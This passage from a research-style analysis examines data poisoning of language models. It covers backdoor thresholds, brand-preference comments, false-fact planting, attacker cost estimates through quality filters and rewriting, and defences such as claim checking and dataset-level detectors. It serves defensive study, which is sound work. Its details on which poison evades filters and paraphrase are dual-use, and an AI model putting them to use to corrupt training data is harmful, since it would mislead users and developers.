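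Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour, measured before later training. This limit is only slightly reassuring, because Hu and colleagues also found that poison in ordinary prose usually worked better than imitation chats, so a backdoor doesn't need the garbled text that filters catch most easily. But Hu and colleagues added the poison after filtering, so they did not measure how much of it a quality classifier would keep.

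### What a filter does to the number and the share

Suppose an attacker wants *n* poisoned documents in the training set, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. On average, the attacker needs

attempts = n / p.

For comments on other people's pages, *p* is about 0.13 percent, which gives the earlier figure of about 190,000 attempts for 250 documents. Because *p* is a product of retention rates, a stage that keeps a fraction *k* of the poison multiplies the number of attempts needed by 1/*k*. The *Olmo 3* quality filter keeps 47.1 percent of the pages that reach it, so it only about doubles that number, while a filter that kept 1 percent would multiply it by 100.

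| Share of poisoned pages the quality filter keeps | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 0.28% | 88,000 |
| 47.1% (*Olmo 3*) | 0.13% | 190,000 |
| 10% | 0.028% | 880,000 |
| 1% | 0.0028% | 8.8 million |

These figures may be too low for comments. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a planted comment of 37 words has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments and six million attempts to match their 420,000 tokens. Nobody appears to have tested whether 250 short comments are enough.

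The share follows a different formula, because the filter removes clean documents too. If it keeps a fraction *a* of the poisoned documents and *b* of the clean ones, the odds that a remaining document is poisoned are

odds after = odds before × a/b.

For DCLM's classifier and Poison Fountain's text, *a* was 42.6 percent and *b* was 11.2 percent, so the odds would rise by a factor of 3.8 even though the classifier removed more than half of the poisoned documents. Whether the filter helps or hurts depends on what the developer would have done without it.

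Suppose a pool has 10 million pages, 1,000 of them poisoned, and the developer has the budget to train on one million. A random million would include about 100 poisoned pages. The classifier would keep 426 poisoned pages and about 1.12 million clean ones, so a million pages drawn from its selection would include about 380 poisoned pages. If the attack needs 250, it would fail under random selection but succeed with the filter. Training on the whole pool would be worse than either, but few developers can afford to train on everything they crawl.

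Damage to a model's general performance depends directly on the poisoned share of its training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared poisoned models with matching clean ones and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share. They used larger shares than most backdoor studies do. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions would presumably do almost no such damage, and developers can reduce the damage by diluting the poison.

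### Planted comments that favour a brand

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted comments change a model. They trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from the *Olmo 3* data, using about 40 tokens per parameter. They poisoned 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the tokens with short questions and answers favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each rivalry they wrote 60 comparisons, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. A model's score is how often it assigned a higher probability to the sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

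They then trained the models on clean instructions and answers, a stage known as instruction tuning. The results for the largest model were:

| Poisoned share of tokens | Preference before instruction tuning | Preference after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The poison shifted the models' preferences, but instruction tuning removed most of the shift. Smaller models kept more of it. At 0.1 percent poison, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Poison without labels such as "Q" and "A", which is the hardest kind to filter, shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before instruction tuning, but no increase remained afterwards.

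With only 20 test comparisons per rivalry, a remaining difference of two or three points could be chance. After tuning, all 15 combinations of model size and poison rate in the main experiment still leaned towards the attacker's choice, which suggests a small real effect. But the combinations shared test questions and clean baselines, so they are not 15 independent pieces of evidence.

These results are more reassuring than those of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who found that poisoned beliefs persisted through later training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different poison and different later training data, and either difference might explain the disagreement. The effect of model size is also uncertain. Larger models lost more of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' experiment, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor became stronger as models grew. Results from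 a model with 1.3 billion parameters are therefore weak evidence about the far larger models that companies deploy.

### Do false claims need a number or a share?

These experiments don't establish whether a small, fixed number of fluent documents can change a model's beliefs. The figure of 250 comes from documents that are half gibberish, which a perplexity filter has a good chance of catching. Fluent text that manipulates beliefs passes filters more easily, but researchers measured its effect by its share of the training data. Assuming that 250 fluent documents are enough would exaggerate the danger.

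The effect of false claims probably depends more on the poisoned share of the training data than the effect of invented triggers does. A larger training set contains more pages with the true areas of Texas and California, and those pages compete with the false ones. Invented triggers face no such competition because clean text doesn't mention them.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that repetition alone may not be enough to teach a model facts. They mixed invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 30 percent of the data or less, a model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of them, but at 40 percent it got 80 percent of the details right. At a 20 percent share, a smaller model failed to learn the biographies even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. They explain that a model with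 limited capacity learns whatever most improves its predictions, which may leave no capacity for rare facts.

An attacker's task is easier than this, because one claim about a printer is far less to learn than the 1.28 million biographies given to the larger model. Gu and colleagues found that models learned more when the data contained fewer biographies, each repeated more often. The critical share also fell as models grew.

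Graf and colleagues' own figures hint that the number matters for fluent claims too. Their larger models trained on more text, so the same share meant more poison. Comparing models that saw similar amounts of poison at very different shares gives a rough test, which is a new calculation from their results:

| Poisoned tokens, approximately | Smaller model, higher share | Shift | Larger model, a tenth of the share | Shift |
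|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 65 million parameters, 0.01% | +9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 0.6 million | 150 million parameters, 0.01% | +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 3 million | 65 million parameters, 0.1% | +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | +17.6 |
| 6 million | 150 million parameters, 0.1% | +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | +18.7 |

The shifts are in percentage points and were measured before instruction tuning. In three of the four rows they are nearly equal, despite the tenfold difference in share. This doesn't settle the question, because model size changes along with the share and the effect levels off at around 20 points. Still, these results make it risky to assume that larger training sets will dilute fluent poison.

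*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a model typically needs 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to adopt a false fact during fine-tuning, where there is much less competing text than in pretraining. Implausible facts take more documents. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents also worked well. A pipeline like *Olmo 3*'s, which repeats its highest-scoring pages up to seven times, might therefore reduce the number of pages an attacker needs.

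*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports diminishing returns from adding more documents per false fact in a model with 8 billion parameters. The rate at which the model believed the false facts rose from 8 percent with one document per fact to 28 percent with 100, but only to 32 percent with 500. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), which continued a model's pretraining on false statements, the model's beliefs changed in abrupt steps. If that also happens in ordinary pretraining, halving the poison could stop an attack just above the threshold for such a step but have no effect on a larger one.

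The missing experiment would repeat Souly and colleagues' design with fluent claims. Researchers would plant a fixed number of documents, perhaps 250, 2,500 and 25,000, and vary the amount of clean text independently of model size. They would choose some subjects that are common in the clean text and some that are rare. The poisoned documents would first have to pass a real curation pipeline, and the models would have to go through all the later training before testing.

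How many attempts an attacker needs depends heavily on whether the number of poisoned tokens matters or their share of the training data. For Graf and colleagues' largest model, 0.001 percent of the training tokens was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments, which would take nearly eight million attempts to plant. For a training run of six trillion tokens, the same eight million attempts would suffice if the number matters. If the share matters, the attacker would need about 900 million attempts, equal to over 40 percent of the number of pages in the October 2026 crawl.

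### What a costly barrier is worth

The third premise fails for the simplest backdoor, at least before later training, because 250 documents are within an attacker's reach. The premise is more plausible for brand preferences planted in comments, mainly because instruction tuning weakened them so much. The reference corpus contributes little to that protection.

A filter that only raises an attacker's costs can still be useful. Suppose each automated attempt costs a tenth of a cent. The *Olmo 3* quality filter would raise the cost of getting 250 documents through from about $90 to $190, which would deter almost nobody. A filter that kept 1 percent of documents would raise it to $8,800, enough to discourage a prankster but not a company or a government. The number of attempts is probably a bigger obstacle than the money, because people who run websites and crawlers are more likely to notice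 nine million planted comments than 190,000.

Barriers that work independently also multiply the number of attempts an attacker needs. If websites blocked 90 percent of automated comments and a filter removed 90 percent of the rest, the attacker would need 100 times as many attempts. But this helps only if the attacker has no easier route. Well-timed edits to Wikipedia might be easier, especially because developers who train directly on Wikipedia may never run its articles through the quality filter.

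## Other ways to use trusted text and trusted sources

A quality classifier learns from trusted text only what good pages tend to look like. Developers can also rewrite pages in the style of that text with a language model, check the pages' claims, accept only certain sources, or search the whole dataset for suspicious groups of documents. Some of these measures work against poisoned pages that get high quality scores.

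### Rewriting pages like Wikipedia

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. A 2024 method called WRAP rewrites pages to match the style of a trusted corpus such as Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this rewriting. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the quality filters, with 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They split the pages into passages of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

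| Planted text | What the team looked for afterwards | Pages that still contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Text repeated after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claims that one product or company beats another | The claim | 65.3% |

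A good paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Random characters and invented triggers have no meaning, so the paraphrasing model usually drops them. A claim that one printer is better than another survives because it is part of the meaning. Most of the harmful answers survived too, but without the trigger they can't teach a model to respond to it. The other triggers that Graf and colleagues tried did no better, though a trigger with a meaning, such as a person's name, might.

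Rewriting therefore hinders some attacks far more than others. An attacker who needed about 190,000 comments to get 250 documents into the training set without rewriting would need nearly 16 million with it if the documents were gibberish, but only about 290,000 if they were brand claims. This protection disappears if the developer also trains on the original pages. Rewriting may also help a false claim that survives it, since Wikipedia-style rewriting raises quality scores on average.

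### Checking claims

Trusted text can also be used to check a page's claims. Wikipedia gives the areas of Texas and California, so a language model that looked them up could reject a page that says California is larger. But Wikipedia is unlikely to show which of two obscure printers is more reliable, and some errors, such as broken logic, don't contradict any recorded fact. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had people read text from Poison Fountain, 42 percent of the documents contained an invented fact and 63 percent contained broken logic.

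They also gave six language models the criteria that the human readers had used, and measured agreement with *kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between the models and the people's majority verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the people themselves. The 0.92 comes from a version of kappa for more than two raters.

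If a model marked 68 percent of the documents as defective, as the human readers did, it would agree with them on 56 percent of the documents by chance, and a kappa of 0.57 would mean agreement on 81 percent. Such a model is too unreliable to replace human readers but could still be a useful filter. Under the same assumption, it would keep about 14 percent of the defective documents and 71 percent of the sound ones, which would cut the odds that a remaining document is defective to a fifth of their original value. The weakest model would keep 27 percent of the defective documents and 43 percent of the sound ones. By comparison, DCLM's classifier kept Poison Fountain's text more often than ordinary English pages.

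This calculation covers the output of only one service, whose makers had not adapted it to these checkers. Running a large model on every page in the web pool would also be expensive, and a small classifier trained on the large model's labels might learn only the style of defective pages.

For code, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend checking that the functions a program uses exist and that the program behaves correctly. The first check would do little against Poison Fountain. Among Python programs that used the standard library, 3.4 percent of Poison Fountain's referred to a name the library doesn't contain, compared with 3.8 percent of real programs. Running the programs would reveal more, including the sample with two swapped instructions, but only if somebody had specified what each program should do.

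Other poisoned data contains no errors. The planted examples in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* were ordinary mathematics questions and answers, along with requests to write a question on a given topic. Training on them made a model more likely to reveal other people's training questions. A language model that judged each example for relevance, safety and privacy, among other things, found only 4 percent of the poisoned examples. Of the examples it flagged, 1.7 percent were poisoned, slightly less than in a random selection. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, that some harmful training data appears benign when its content is screened.

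### Removing a known subject

Content filters work much better when developers know what they want to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help somebody make a weapon. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. They also trained a small classifier, partly on expert-labelled examples, to decide which matching documents were harmless.

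For the main part of training, they used the keyword list alone and dropped every match, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject when they had to assess each possible answer separately, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use the information when a prompt contained it.

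O'Brien and colleagues had several advantages over a developer looking for poisoned documents. They had thousands of examples of what to remove and a test that showed whether the filter had worked. The scientists who wrote the documents weren't trying to avoid the keywords. The team could also discard both true and false statements, because they wanted the model to know nothing about the subject, whereas a developer who wants a model to give good advice about printers has to keep the honest pages.

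The filter also didn't have to be perfect. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. They cite two studies in which models trained on data filtered for harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. A backdoor that removes refusals affects such a tendency, so deleting everything that looks harmful may not be the right defence against it.

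### Judging where text comes from

Comment attacks work partly because a pipeline treats a reader's comment like the article above it. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from articles during text extraction, so that developers can drop the comments or filter them more strictly. They have not tested this, but dropping comments should stop the attack wherever the software identifies them. The main drawback would be losing text from forums, where readers' posts are the content. DCLM's reference corpus includes such posts, from ELI5.

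They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can comment without an account. Of the 372,883 pages with comments in their larger count, 23 percent allowed this. Such pages make up less than 1 percent of all web pages, so the rule would affect little data. If attackers could use only those pages, they would need about 840,000 attempts, instead of 190,000, to plant 250 documents. But some attackers would create accounts. Website owners could make attacks harder by limiting how often people post and by checking for repetitive comments. Because most pages with comments use WordPress, a change to its default settings could have a large effect.

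A third suggestion is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. This can't help with pages that have no earlier copy, and about a third of the pages in the August 2026 crawl came from new addresses. An attacker could also post early and wait. Developers might learn more by looking for comments that later disappear, since a moderator may have deleted them. Keeping the oldest of several near-copies, rather than the newest as *Olmo 3* does, would make it harder for an attacker to replace a popular article with an altered version.

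Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Reddit for posts announcing where people serve poisoned data, and found eight addresses that people said were serving generated text or code. Common Crawl had archived such output from three of them. A developer could block those addresses without analysing any text. This helps against Poison Fountain, which generates a new response to each request, so a list of known poisoned documents wouldn't include the next one. But blocking the service's own address doesn't stop other websites from passing its output to crawlers.

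Lists also miss undisclosed sites, and an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would not announce an address. The team found 564 distinct documents from the three announced addresses and another 4,353 on two sites that no post in their data had mentioned, both run by the developer of Iocaine. A list based on the posts would have caught only 11 percent of these documents.

The strictest approach is to train only on vetted sources. Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents available for *Olmo 3*, so rejecting all crawled pages would remove nearly all of them. Approving individual websites would recover some of this text, but probably not much from home inspectors and others whose pages already score badly. Vetted sources can also contain planted text, as the paid edits to Wikipedia show.

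A developer could compromise by requiring vetted sources only for subjects where manipulation could do the most harm, such as vaccines. The developer could use a keyword list, as O'Brien and colleagues did, to find and remove pages on those subjects from unvetted sources. The model would then learn about vaccines from fewer sources, but an attacker would have to get text into one of those sources or avoid the keywords.

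### Searching the dataset for groups

Examining documents one at a time can understate the danger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a few poisoned examples that fail to install a backdoor on their own can install a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Semi-verified algorithms and some practical detectors examine the whole dataset, although researchers have developed most of these detectors for images.

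*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng et al., 2023) uses a small set of clean images to expose poisoned ones. It trains a model to have both a low loss on the clean set and a high loss on the full dataset. These two aims largely cancel out for clean images in the dataset, but poisoned images are only pushed towards a high loss, so they stand out. When poison is rare, most of that push falls on clean images, so the method first selects images that are likely to be poisoned and raises the loss only on those. In 56 attack settings, it was more consistent than seven earlier detectors. It assumes that at most half the data is poisoned, whereas semi-verified learning allows a dishonest majority.

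Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, add verified examples of poison. Their method compares each image with a few dozen verified ones and calculates

suspicion = sum of e^(τs) over the poisoned examples / sum of e^(τs) over all the verified examples,

where *s* is the similarity between the two images and τ controls how much the closest examples dominate. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned example and 0.5 to each of two clean ones. Its suspicion is e⁹/(e⁹ + 2e⁵), or 0.96.

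Han and colleagues tested SAGE on a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs, 500 of them poisoned. Against three attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 and discarded less than 2 percent of the data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. Spreading the verified clean examples across categories mattered more than having many of them, which suggests that a varied reference corpus would be more useful than a large, narrow one.

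The verified poison is hard to obtain. A developer can collect examples from Poison Fountain, but has none from an attack that nobody has noticed. Relying only on clean examples is risky too. Han and colleagues cite tests of five detectors whose performance collapsed when less than 1 percent of their supposedly clean examples were poisoned. For one detector, a single poisoned image among 100 was enough. In the same tests, professional annotators missed over 86 percent of the poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels. Reference corpora built from forum posts or user conversations may not be clean enough for detectors this sensitive.

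*TraceGuard* describes a detector for poisoned image-caption pairs that uses public models that embed images and text, rather than verified examples. Similar images should usually have similar captions, so the detector looks for pairs that break this pattern and for phrases that recur across many captions. It ranks every pair on six such measures and removes those that rank near the top on several. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poisoned pairs and 5.4 percent of the clean ones.

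The defence did worse when attackers knew how it worked. In one attack, using two alternative wordings reduced the share of poison it caught to 12.7 percent, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6 to 16.5 percent. Another attack evaded the defence almost completely by changing both images and text, but these changes cut the attack's success rate from 87 to 8 percent even without a defence. Evading the defence can therefore weaken an attack, but it doesn't always.

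Rare poison is a bigger problem for web data. For one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5 percent. Poison on the web might make up 0.1 percent of a training set or much less. TraceGuard also removed 5 to 10 percent of the data in clean single-source datasets and 20 percent of the data in a clean mixed dataset. Only one of its six measures, how often a phrase recurs, would work on text without images.

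Poisoned text can form groups too. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a defence for chatbots that look up documents before answering. In 896 of 900 test cases, the embeddings of the retrieved poisoned documents were closer to one another than to those of the genuine ones. Such a group is much easier to find among a handful of search results than among billions of pages, where advertisements, syndicated news and fan sites also form tight groups. A developer who tries this should search before rewriting the pages, because paraphrasing removes repeated phrases but keeps the claim they express.
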